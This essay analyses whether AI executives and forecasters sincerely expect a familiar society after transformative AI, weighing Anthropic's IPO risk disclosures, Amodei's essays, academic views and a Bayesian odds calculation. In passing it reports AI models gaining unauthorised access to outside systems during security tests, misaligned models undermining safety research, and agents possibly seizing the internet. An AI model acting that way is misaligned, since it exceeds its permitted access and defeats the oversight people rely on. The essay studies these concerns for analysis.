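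The commercial explanation can account for almost anything a company publishes, because someone in its audience will have wanted to hear it. To be testable, the explanation has to predict how a company's depiction of the future changes with the audience. In statements made in the same months about the same future period, a company should describe more upheaval to investors and recruits than to customers and voters. If it describes the same amount to everyone, or volunteers upheaval to the people most likely to be upset by it, something other than the wish to sell is shaping the depiction.

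### General Motors' Futurama

General Motors combined radical technology with familiar life in Futurama, its exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair. Visitors sat in moving armchairs and looked down on the designer Norman Bel Geddes's huge model of America in 1960. Motorways with separate lanes for different speeds crossed the country, and radio signals kept the cars a safe distance apart. In the rebuilt cities, people walked on raised pavements above the traffic.

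Bel Geddes left most of the rest unchanged. The model had farms, orchards and small towns, and families drove between them in their own cars. Visitors got off the ride at a full-sized 1960 street corner, where General Motors displayed the cars it was selling in 1939.

General Motors sold cars but not roads, and its cars were worth more to people who had good roads. The columnist Walter Lippmann remarked at the time that the company had spent a small fortune to convince Americans that they would have to rebuild their cities and highways at public expense. The familiar households helped to sell both cars and roads, because a family that expects to live much as before, only farther from work, will want both.

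General Motors' commercial motive did not make its picture of the future false. Congress funded a national motorway network in 1956 and millions of families moved to suburbs, although radio signals did not control the distance between their cars. The company had campaigned for roads, so it helped bring about the future it advertised. AI companies can also help bring about the technology they describe, but they have much less power to keep the life around it familiar, because AI agents may do the work that people now drive to offices to do.

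### Everyday life in AI advertising

Consumer advertisements for AI mostly show homes, errands and small ambitions. In OpenAI's ChatGPT campaign of September 2025, one man cooks for a date, another trains to do pull-ups, and a brother and sister take a road trip. Google's 2025 Super Bowl commercial shows a father rehearsing for a job interview with Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and drawing his best answers from raising his daughter. For the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic made comic films about people who ask a chatbot, played by an actor, for help getting fit or talking to their mothers. The chatbot starts to answer, then breaks off to advertise something. Anthropic was joking about its rivals' plans to put advertising in their products.

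The commercials reveal little about what the companies expect of the 2030s. They were selling products that were already available, which people did use for recipes and interviews, and thirty seconds is too short to explain a new economy. The commercials do show which side of AI the companies choose to present to customers. Google's film shows AI helping a man get a job, although Google's executives presumably know that many people fear losing their jobs to AI.

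OpenAI's commercial for the 2025 Super Bowl comes closer to the combined picture, because it presents ChatGPT as one of the largest changes in history and shows people using it in everyday life. Animated dots form a fire, a wheel and other landmarks of human invention, and then show ChatGPT helping with tasks such as a business plan and a language lesson.

### What Anthropic has to tell investors

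Anthropic has wide freedom in its advertising, but its registration statement comes under much stricter rules. Regulators require a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document misstated something important to investors or left out a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove intent to deceive, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it took care. A 1995 law shields many corporate forecasts from such suits, but not those made in an initial public offering. However, judges are more willing to dismiss a complaint about an optimistic forecast that came with specific warnings.

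Leaving out a danger can therefore cost a company a great deal, while adding one usually costs it little. A filing thus tends to emphasize danger, much as an advertisement emphasizes comfort, and is not a neutral record of what executives believe. Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings (IPOs), notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. The rules also restrict what a company may publish elsewhere. The notice that Anthropic (2026) posted on its website that day gives little beyond the stock symbol and the addresses of two banks, and states that the offering will be made only through a prospectus.

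Anthropic still listed many risks by ordinary standards. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, so a long list doesn't necessarily mean that a product is dangerous, and the content of Anthropic's list is more informative than its length.

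On jobs, Amodei has been far more specific in public than his company is in the filing. He has named a share of entry-level office jobs and a range of years. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a passage on page 186, outside the risk factors, in which Anthropic expects AI to affect the economy and society in ways that "could create significant disruption". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds job displacement among the listed risks, but only as something that might become a cost to Anthropic. A worker who loses a job matters to such a document chiefly if the loss leads to a lawsuit, a lost customer or a new law. Chakravorti also finds one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of people losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about what its products cost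 everyone else. (He runs a register of such costs, so he has a project of his own to promote.)

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's filing also treat regulation differently. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei firmly believes that governments will have to act, though he wants them to impose the least burden that will do the job. In a passage that Ortutay quotes from the filing, Anthropic tells investors that an accident at any leading AI company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business. The two positions are compatible, since a law can both protect the public and reduce profits, but the filing presents new laws mainly as a hazard.

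The filing's bluntest warnings are about loss of control. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure alignment may decline, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

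Before the filing, one Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied the filing's risk factors. The publication The State of AI described the dilemma facing the lawyers. If Anthropic described the danger as its own staff did, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers and hostile senators a damaging admission. If it played the danger down, a senior safety researcher would be on record contradicting the filing. This passage protected Anthropic against the second problem by acknowledging the concern inside the company. Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan gives as a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity, would have been a much larger admission.

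Liability only partly explains this passage. Nobody could sue over human extinction, so the threat of lawsuits gives a company more reason to list smaller disasters that shareholders and courts would survive. It might still mention extinction because its staff had raised the subject publicly, or because its executives consider the risk real and important.

Mills calls the filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Both can be right, because Mills is comparing the filing with those of other companies and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what he thinks the danger really is. If Mowshowitz is right, investors also like continuity, at least in a company whose shares they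 are buying.

Anthropic's other statements from those months were calmer. In August, it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and it judged that its models had not reached the threshold at which AI-driven research triggers extra safeguards, as the investment platform Webull reported. By early November, it was warning that future models might soon reach that threshold (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*). In a further amendment to its filing on November 10, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to correct its filing quickly, but Anthropic's models were also improving quickly, so the legal rules may not have caused the change.

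Neither the essays nor the filing describes a very strange society, and a prospectus could hardly do so. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains which shares carry votes and gives a company run by the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. These arrangements mean something only if courts, contracts and stock exchanges survive. Investors therefore want the economy to change beyond recognition while their claim on it stays the same. Private investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI even though it had warned them that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

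### The same law applied to SpaceX

SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, wrote its prospectus under the same law. It warned that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot, Grok, carry greater risks than its standard products, and that changing laws could bring fines and lost customers. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors among the prospectus's more than 250 pages. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has warned for over a decade that AI could destroy humanity, yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to take its risk factors to such existential extremes.

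So securities law doesn't automatically lead a company to give that kind of warning, even when its chief executive has given it himself. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so an AI disaster might matter less to its shareholders.

### Executives who predict the end of work

Musk is also the clearest exception to the idea that sellers promise continuity. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within ten to twenty years and money would eventually become irrelevant. He compared future work to playing sports or growing vegetables in the back garden. Earlier that month, Tesla's shareholders had approved a pay package for him that depends partly on delivering a million robots.

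Musk forecasts that work will become optional and money will disappear. Tesla's investors would like this to be true, since a machine that makes work optional would sell in enormous numbers. But he said it where workers could hear it too, and it offers little comfort to anyone who lives on a wage, so evidently not everyone with something to sell tries to reassure the public. Even so, he keeps part of present-day life, including gardens, sports and video games.

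Amodei is a harder case for the commercial account. He volunteered his forecast about entry-level jobs to the general public, the people it was most likely to upset, and coupled it with a call for higher taxes that could fall on his own company. A defender of the account could answer that employers buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and may be pleased to hear that it can replace junior staff. That could be true, but if promises of jobs are explained as appeals to voters and predictions of job losses as appeals to employers, then no statement about jobs could count against the account.

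### Warnings as marketing

Critics often argue, similarly, that warnings of catastrophe are really advertising. A company that calls its product dangerous implies that the product is powerful, and one that talks constantly about safety may look like the right supplier for a cautious bank. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above an earlier range of $70 to $78, in what *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls the largest IPO in history. The 93 pages of risks did not deter investors, though nobody knows what they would have paid without them.

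A journalist who collected public statements by the heads of the largest technology companies in late 2024 found that most played down fears of AI, the opposite of what one would expect if fear sold it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for advanced AI, told a reporter in 2023 that the technology was "no different than how microwaves work". Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, so Huang did not need to frighten people. Elon Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who had spoken of extinction. The other leaders who had done so ran the specialised laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and Google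 DeepMind.

That is good evidence against the theory that the whole industry invented the danger to sell its products. It is weaker evidence that the laboratories' leaders are sincere, because laboratories and established companies had different commercial interests. A new laboratory has few customers and needs researchers and donors, who may respond to the claim that its work could decide humanity's future. An established company sells software and advertising to customers who want those products to keep working as they do now. A purely commercial theory would therefore predict roughly the division the journalist found.

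The commercial explanation would also predict that a laboratory's leaders warn less as its sales grow. Altman's record fits this prediction. The warning that Senator Blumenthal read back to him dates from 2015, and by late 2023 Altman was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. A commenter on the journalist's article thought this was consistent with Altman having used the danger to raise money, then no longer talking about it once it became inconvenient. The journalist agreed that OpenAI had probably gained most from the fear, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015, when an influential book on superintelligence had just come out. An employee at one of the leading companies, who had talked privately with many of the people involved, told the journalist that the concern was usually genuine.

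Anthropic fits the prediction less well. Amodei published his optimistic essay first and his warnings later, when the company was much larger and would soon need the goodwill of public investors. He also hedged the second essay heavily. Frazier (2026), who advises some scepticism because of Amodei's financial stake, quotes him in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* as writing that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". If Amodei had been trying to impress people with the power of his product, he would have had little reason to add that.

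Whether a warning helps a company commercially also depends on its subject. Warning that criminals will want a model because it is so capable makes the product look good. Anthropic's admission that it may be losing its ability to measure whether its models are safe weakens its claim to be the careful supplier. But the admission wasn't purely against Anthropic's interest, because leaving it out of the document where it appeared could have led to lawsuits. Frankness about danger can also create legal risk. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic lists its own public statements about AI risk among its risk factors, because they "may be used against us in litigation".

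Conduct that costs a company money is harder to dismiss as marketing. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that the company told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. A firm might accept such losses for the sake of its reputation, but accepting them makes it more likely that its executives mean what they say about the misuse of AI. It isn't evidence of whether those executives expect most people to have jobs in 2040.

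## The case that authors mean what they say

Most of what looks calculated in an essay about the future could also come from someone writing down what they expect. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely", and immediately adds that they could very easily be wrong. An insincere author would write the same, so this doesn't show that he is sincere. But he also argues at length for the pace he describes, and readers can check whether someone who accepted that argument would expect the future he describes.

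### Amodei's limits on speed

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work unaided for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how fast it could change the world. He rejects both the view that it would solve everything within days and the view that it would add very little because data and social habits already hold progress back.

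He borrows his method from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little by training more pilots, and a world with plenty of intelligence will likewise run short of something else. He lists five things:

- The speed of the physical world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
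- Complexity. In a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- Human constraints. Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that work, as happened with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some energy.

Given time, AI could get around some of these limits, for example by learning from cell cultures what researchers now learn from live animals. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes, drives perhaps half of all progress in biology. Scientists could have made many of these discoveries sooner. For example, they had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could speed up such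 discoveries at least tenfold, which is how he gets 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

So the tame pace follows from premises that Amodei states and that a biologist could dispute, which is good evidence that he believes it. However, his argument is about how fast science can go, with little on whether people will still have elections or salaries. His discussion of human constraints comes closest, but there he assumes that laws and governments will keep changing slowly, so the argument can't show that familiar institutions will last.

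Amodei's essay includes two remarks that an author who only wanted to reassure people would have left out. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy, and writes that its triumph is "perhaps not even likely" without great sacrifice. He also expects people to stay useful at work for a while, but thinks the present economic system will stop making sense after that. The pastimes he mentions are his own. He uses playing video games, swimming and cycling up mountains to show that people enjoy things they aren't the best at and aren't paid for.

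Amodei predicts much less continuity than a reader may remember. He forecasts the pace of science, hopes for democracy, and expects wages to eventually lose their central place. It is easy to argue that he means what he says, partly because he claims so little.

### Academics who expect continuity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not sell AI, and they expect more continuity than Amodei does. This makes the expectation that society will stay recognizable less suspicious than it would be if only people who sell AI held it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as normal in the way electricity and the internet are. They think it will transform the economy, but over decades, with people and organisations staying in control. They also expect controlling AI to make up more and more of people's work. They call this their median outcome and attach no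 probabilities to it.

Writers who expect society to stay recognizable mainly argue that better AI models change little until companies turn them into products, people adopt the products, and organizations rearrange themselves around them. The last step is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. They needed about 40 years to work out that motors could go anywhere in the building, which let them lay out the factory around an assembly line.

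Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as who is likely to commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They explained the delay largely by safety. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project objects that this evidence comes from the most cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy software, but in a study it cites, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving the hospital.

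The team cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have it, including to build the next one. The team expected this to become a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, eventually producing systems that could help remove the other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also argues that AI need not always learn slowly. Developers of self-driving cars needed over two decades, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so future AI systems might learn from far less data than current ones.

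Doctors' use of ChatGPT is good evidence against the claim that people are slow to use AI, but weaker evidence against the point about factories, because a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT still works in the same hospital for the same salary. The main disagreement is over whether much better AI could also speed up the reorganisation of workplaces. The history of past technologies can't settle this, because none of them could give advice on how to reorganise.

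Narayanan and Kapoor show that a writer can expect continuity without having a product to sell. But they support Amodei's picture less than they first appear to. They expect society to change slowly because they expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they decline to predict what lies beyond the world they sketch. Amodei assumes a "country of geniuses" within a few years and asks what follows. If he is right about the technology, much of their reason for expecting ordinary careers disappears. Because the two forecasts answer different questions, they are not two independent sources for the same prediction.

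Narayanan and Kapoor also have a stake in their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that their essay on the subject quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book for 2027. Most of this came after the essay, so it can't explain why they wrote it, though it might make the view harder to give up. But in the same guide they discouraged support that would have helped them, telling readers who had adopted their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 that one product was a poor reason to change their minds about the course of AI.

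A critic on LessWrong suspects, in *ai is not normal technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, himself included, would like it to be true. That may well explain its popularity, but it doesn't explain why Narayanan and Kapoor believe it. The word "normal" may also persuade people who never read the argument. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats the choice of word as at least partly rhetorical, and Narayanan himself complains that people hear it and assume they know what he means.

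### What each side thought by late 2026

Narayanan restated the view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July 2026. He still thought the framework correct, "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The 2025 essay had already said that such improvement was possible but that a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a single breakthrough. In the keynote he argued that even if a company managed it within a year, people would not suddenly be put out of work, because the remaining obstacles, such as clinical trials, regulation and unreliable agents, lie outside the laboratory. His team had found that over about 24 months the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

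He conceded that jobs would be radically different, and he agreed that in one sense AGI was already here, since present models have most of the economic potential and society needs decades to use it. He also mixed forecast with preference. He thought a world where AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian, even if those systems were aligned. He said a future in which people keep control isn't guaranteed, but he wants to work towards it. The 2025 essay had openly presented "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription, so a reader who wants only the prediction has to separate it out. In October, The Ezra Klein Show invited him to make the same case to a general audience in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

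The AI Futures Project forecasters moved further. They had pushed their dates back somewhat in late 2025. But according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), by November 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027 and put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. His opponent, the researcher Ege Erdil, put it at about 20%. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed, including that society needs a plan in either case. Kokotajlo had therefore come to expect Narayanan's framework to break sooner, and Narayanan had become more explicit about what would break it.

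### What "The Adolescence of Technology" shows

Amodei's second long essay is the best single test of whether he had been soothing people. It appeared in January 2026 and was meant to "jolt people awake". Axios, which received it in advance, reported that it ran to 38 pages.

On work, Amodei repeats his forecast about entry-level office jobs and gives reasons why workers may not recover as they did before. Farmers moved to factories when machines took over farming, but he argues that AI will also be good at whatever new jobs appear, and that it improves within months at the things it does badly. He thinks AI is advancing from lower levels of ability to higher ones, so the people who suffer first may be those of lower intellectual ability, which retraining can't change. He worries that they could form an unemployed or very poorly paid underclass. He is unlikely to have included this to reassure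 readers.

He is nearly as blunt about politics. He says a government could record every conversation in public places, probably without violating the US Constitution, and use AI to work out who is loyal. He would support new legislation against this and maybe a constitutional amendment. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate for AI companies, including his own.

Much of the difference between Amodei's two essays comes from their subjects, since the first described only a future where everything goes right. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the second essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. He guessed that Amodei wrote it for people who know the basics, haven't thought much about the matter and will listen because of who is speaking.

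Amodei has also changed his mind, at least about timing. In 2024 he relied on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. He argued that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do more of the other 10%, and this could employ almost everyone, perhaps until a little after the country of geniuses arrived. By 2026 he writes that the principle starts to break down if AIs are thousands of times more productive than people, because even a tiny cost of dealing with a person could make the trade pointless. He would "bet pretty strongly" against an ordinary recovery. He always expected comparative advantage to fail eventually, so he seems to have brought the date forward. He had already warned about jobs in 2025, so he didn't adopt that view for the 2026 essay.

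The direction of the change is some evidence that he means what he says, because by his own account politicians were then more interested in AI's opportunities than in its risks. But he may still have mixed motives, even within a single paragraph. He argues that a human touch may not protect many jobs, and gives the example of his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy and found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. The story supports his gloomy prediction about employment, but it also promotes Claude.

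Mowshowitz likes much of the essay but thinks Amodei is still marginalizing views that sound strange. Early in his essay, Amodei warns against "doomerism" and blames some earlier campaigners for language that recalled religion or science fiction. Mowshowitz replies that a future with powerful AI is bound to sound like science fiction, and that Amodei's own essay begins with a scene from the film *Contact*. He also objects to the mild term "autonomy risks" for what he would call an AI takeover. He thinks people who would rather not listen will use such language as an excuse not to.

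Amodei thus kept his rule about tone in an essay intended to frighten people, which suggests that the rule was never mainly about comfort. He may use it to get a hearing, as he half admitted in 2024. He may also distrust the views themselves. He writes that in more than a decade of building AI systems, he has often seen neat theoretical stories turn out wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the theory Amodei criticises, in which an AI pursues only one narrow goal, is a caricature of what worried people believe. Amodei could be sincere even if Mowshowitz is right, since people often sincerely reject a poor version of an opponent's argument.

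Mowshowitz's other objection matters more for what society would look like. Amodei discusses taxes, laws and employment as though the country of geniuses would stay at about the same level for years. Mowshowitz argues that it would very quickly build something far more capable, and that it would then be too late for policies designed for the steady period. Amodei had addressed this in a 2024 footnote, where he wrote that AI would probably build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because the limits on speed would still hold. His picture of a society that still has familiar legislatures and tax offices depends heavily on that claim. He can believe it sincerely and still be wrong, and in the 2026 essay he writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its successors on its own.

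### How a motive can become a belief

An author can be both sincere and strategic, since people can come to believe something because it is useful to say.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), which reports two experiments with 688 people. Participants did a mentally demanding task. The researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had performed better than others. Before the meetings, participants privately estimated how well they had done. Those who knew they would have a chance to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident than the rest. Random variation in feedback also made some participants more confident, and they were then better at convincing people. Believing your own claims therefore helps you persuade others, which may be why people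 do it.

Estimating your own score invites self-flattery in a way that forecasting society's future may not. *Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele, tests something closer to such a forecast. They ran field experiments at two international debating competitions, where chance decides who argues for or against a motion, so the two sides should hold the same opinions on average until they learn their roles. Before the debates, the researchers asked debaters factual questions related to the motion, with rewards to encourage honest answers. They also asked about debaters' attitudes to the motion and their confidence in their position. On all three measures, debaters leaned towards their assigned side.

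Debaters at such events typically have about a quarter of an hour to prepare. The head of an AI company spends years making the case for the company to recruits, customers, officials and investors. If the same process works on him, he could pass any test of honesty while his beliefs drift towards what his job requires. Other writers face this risk too. Narayanan and Kapoor have a newsletter named after their thesis, and the AI Futures Project team remarks that it has ended up as the "AI will be fast" people, opposite them.

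The experiments show that an interest can shape what a person honestly thinks, so sincerity is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. They don't show how large the effect is in any of these people. The experiments assigned roles at random, whereas Amodei presumably chose to run Anthropic partly because of what he already believed. The researchers also measured beliefs soon after people learned their roles. Over years, contrary evidence might weaken such a belief, or repetition might strengthen it.

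### Tests of sincerity

Comparing people's private and public statements would expose deception, but outsiders rarely see the private ones. For Amodei, the best substitute is his own later account. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic and other safety advocates had asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, because nothing more seemed possible. He now says these are "not enough". He is admitting that Anthropic fitted its requests to its audience. He doesn't say the same of his predictions, but readers who inferred from the mild requests that he expected mild changes would have been mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor have left no comparable record, though Narayanan gave a room of specialists much the same view he had published for a general audience. AI Futures Project moved its strangest material to an epilogue but still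 published it, so anyone can compare it with the main text.

Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than words. In September 2026, about a month before his company filed to sell shares, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that over the last few months he had become convinced that developers must slow how fast they improve AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that large groups of AI agents outside anyone's control could seize the internet, perhaps within half a year. Investors were about to pay for rapid growth, so this looks like a statement against interest, meaning one that could hurt the person who makes it. But a general slowdown could also protect a company that is ahead, and asking for one is a smaller sacrifice than stopping alone. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is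 much too weak*, wanted Amodei's warning to be much stronger.

The call for a slowdown also helps interpret the "tame" footnote, in which Amodei put his predicted pace near the limit of what society could absorb. He asked for a slower pace two years later, which fits an author who saw tameness partly as a goal. In the essay calling for the slowdown, he repeats that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and bring a renaissance of democracy, so his fears about the pace grew without changing his hopeful picture.

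Other sacrifices are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Someone could make that pledge because they expect the economy to become unrecognizable and a fortune to soon be of little use, but a generous person who expects money to matter as much as ever could make it too. Narayanan says that people who expect AI to replace them should get rich quickly and that people who expect it to help them should build skills. He follows his own advice by spending what he reports is about ten hours a week on learning, but a computer science professor would have good reason to do that anyway. The AI Futures Project forecasters took a clearer risk by publicly grading their own predictions and reporting that measured progress had been slower than they forecast.

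Authors with no AI to sell also depict a recognizable society, which is good evidence against the commercial explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. AI Futures Project expects enormous upheaval but still kept an American president in *AI 2040*. The elections in Amodei's essay therefore don't need a sales motive to explain them. The same comparison can't test whether authors keep familiar governments because they want officials to take them seriously, since all of these authors want that. Amodei has testified to the Senate, Narayanan has spent much of his career advising policymakers, and the AI Futures Project team edited its scenario with Washington in mind. Without a group of authors who don't care what officials think, nobody can tell how much of the familiar government in these texts comes from that wish.

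Revisions show whether an author responds to evidence, once there is evidence to respond to. AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier, which a team interested only in sounding the alarm would have avoided, and its forecasts for 2027 can soon be checked. Amodei revised his view of work in a way that was awkward for his company. Narayanan and Kapoor have revised least, but they predict change over decades, so if they are right, two years of events should not change their view much. Someone merely attached to the thesis would also have revised little so far. But they say they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and a rapid reorganisation of work across many industries would be strong evidence against them.

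The tests support Amodei's sincerity about the danger and the limits on speed. They also give fairly strong support for the AI Futures Project forecasters' sincerity about timing, and they reveal no sign of bad faith in Narayanan and Kapoor. They provide much less evidence about whether these writers believe the familiar parts of the futures they describe. None of them has staked money or reputation on what households will look like. Amodei's call for a slowdown concerns the pace of AI, and his pledge to give away most of his wealth would make sense in either a familiar economy or an unrecognizable one. The tests also can't distinguish a belief that came from evidence from one that came from years of making the case. To do that, someone would have to record what people expect of ordinary life before they join an AI company, after several years there, and after they leave.

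## Calculating how far a familiar picture should move a reader

A reader of an essay about a future with ordinary elections and jobs often can't find out whether its author believed it. The reader can still work out roughly how far to change their mind by estimating how often different kinds of author would have written such an essay.

### Bayes' rule with odds

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 30% probability has odds of 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this form:

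> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

*Bayes rule odds form* illustrates this with a murder. A detective initially thinks Professor Plum is half as likely as Miss Scarlet to be the killer, so the odds are 1 to 2. The detective then learns that the killer used a lead pipe. Plum would use a lead pipe 60% of the time and Scarlet 6% of the time, so the detective multiplies Plum's odds by 10. The new odds are 10 to 2, which makes Plum five times as likely as Scarlet to be the killer. If Scarlet had been equally likely to use a lead pipe, the weapon would not have changed the odds, however likely Plum was to use one.

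### One familiar essay

Suppose that, before opening the essay, a reader gives a 30% chance to the claim that society stays recognizable after transformative AI. Sincere authors write what they expect and forecast fairly well, so they depict a familiar society 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Strategic authors depict a familiar society every time because they want its effect on the audience. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

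| Who might have written the essay | Society in the essay | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere authors only | Familiar | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 63% |
| Strategic authors only | Familiar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 40% sincere, 60% strategic | Familiar | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.35 | 37% |
| 40% sincere, 60% strategic | Unfamiliar | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 10% |

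If all authors are sincere, a familiar essay is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, so the odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63%. If all are strategic, they would have written the same essay either way, and the reader stays at 30%.

*The Bottom Line* illustrates these two extremes with two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The boxes' owners bid to hire a clever arguer, who then lists every sign that the winning bidder's box is the right one. The arguer's conclusion shows only which owner bid more. A curious person who examines both boxes before writing down a conclusion might use very similar words, but would have reached a different conclusion if the boxes had been different.

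When a group includes both sincere and strategic authors, the reader has to add up the familiar pictures from both. If the claim is true, sincere authors with a familiar picture account for 32% of all essays (80% of 40%) and strategic authors for another 60%, which makes 92%. If it is false, the sincere part shrinks to 8% and the total is 68%. The ratio of these totals, 1.35, raises the reader's belief in the claim to 37%, so the essay still deserves some weight, but allowing for strategic authors removes most of its effect. Strategic authors write most of the familiar essays, so seeing a familiar picture also lowers the chance that its author is sincere from 40% to 20%.

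An unfamiliar essay from the same group has a much larger effect, lowering belief from 30% to about 10%. Strategic authors never write one, so the likelihood ratio is the same as if every author were sincere. A statement against interest therefore keeps its full weight even when most authors are untrustworthy. About three essays in four will be familiar and raise the reader's belief a little, while the fourth will lower it a lot. The average belief across all the essays is still 30%.

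This calculation depends on whether the essay would have been different if the future were going to be different, and an author's honesty doesn't guarantee that it would. Cunningham had pictured a world like the present because he had never examined the question, so an essay he wrote then would have belonged with the strategic ones. So would an honest essay whose author kept the parliament to make the story easier to follow.

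### Discounting stops at the starting belief

Suppose the reader took the essay at face value, went from 30% to 63%, and then learned that the author would have written it whatever they believed. The reader should go back to 30%, but no lower, because the author would have written the same essay whether or not society will stay recognizable.

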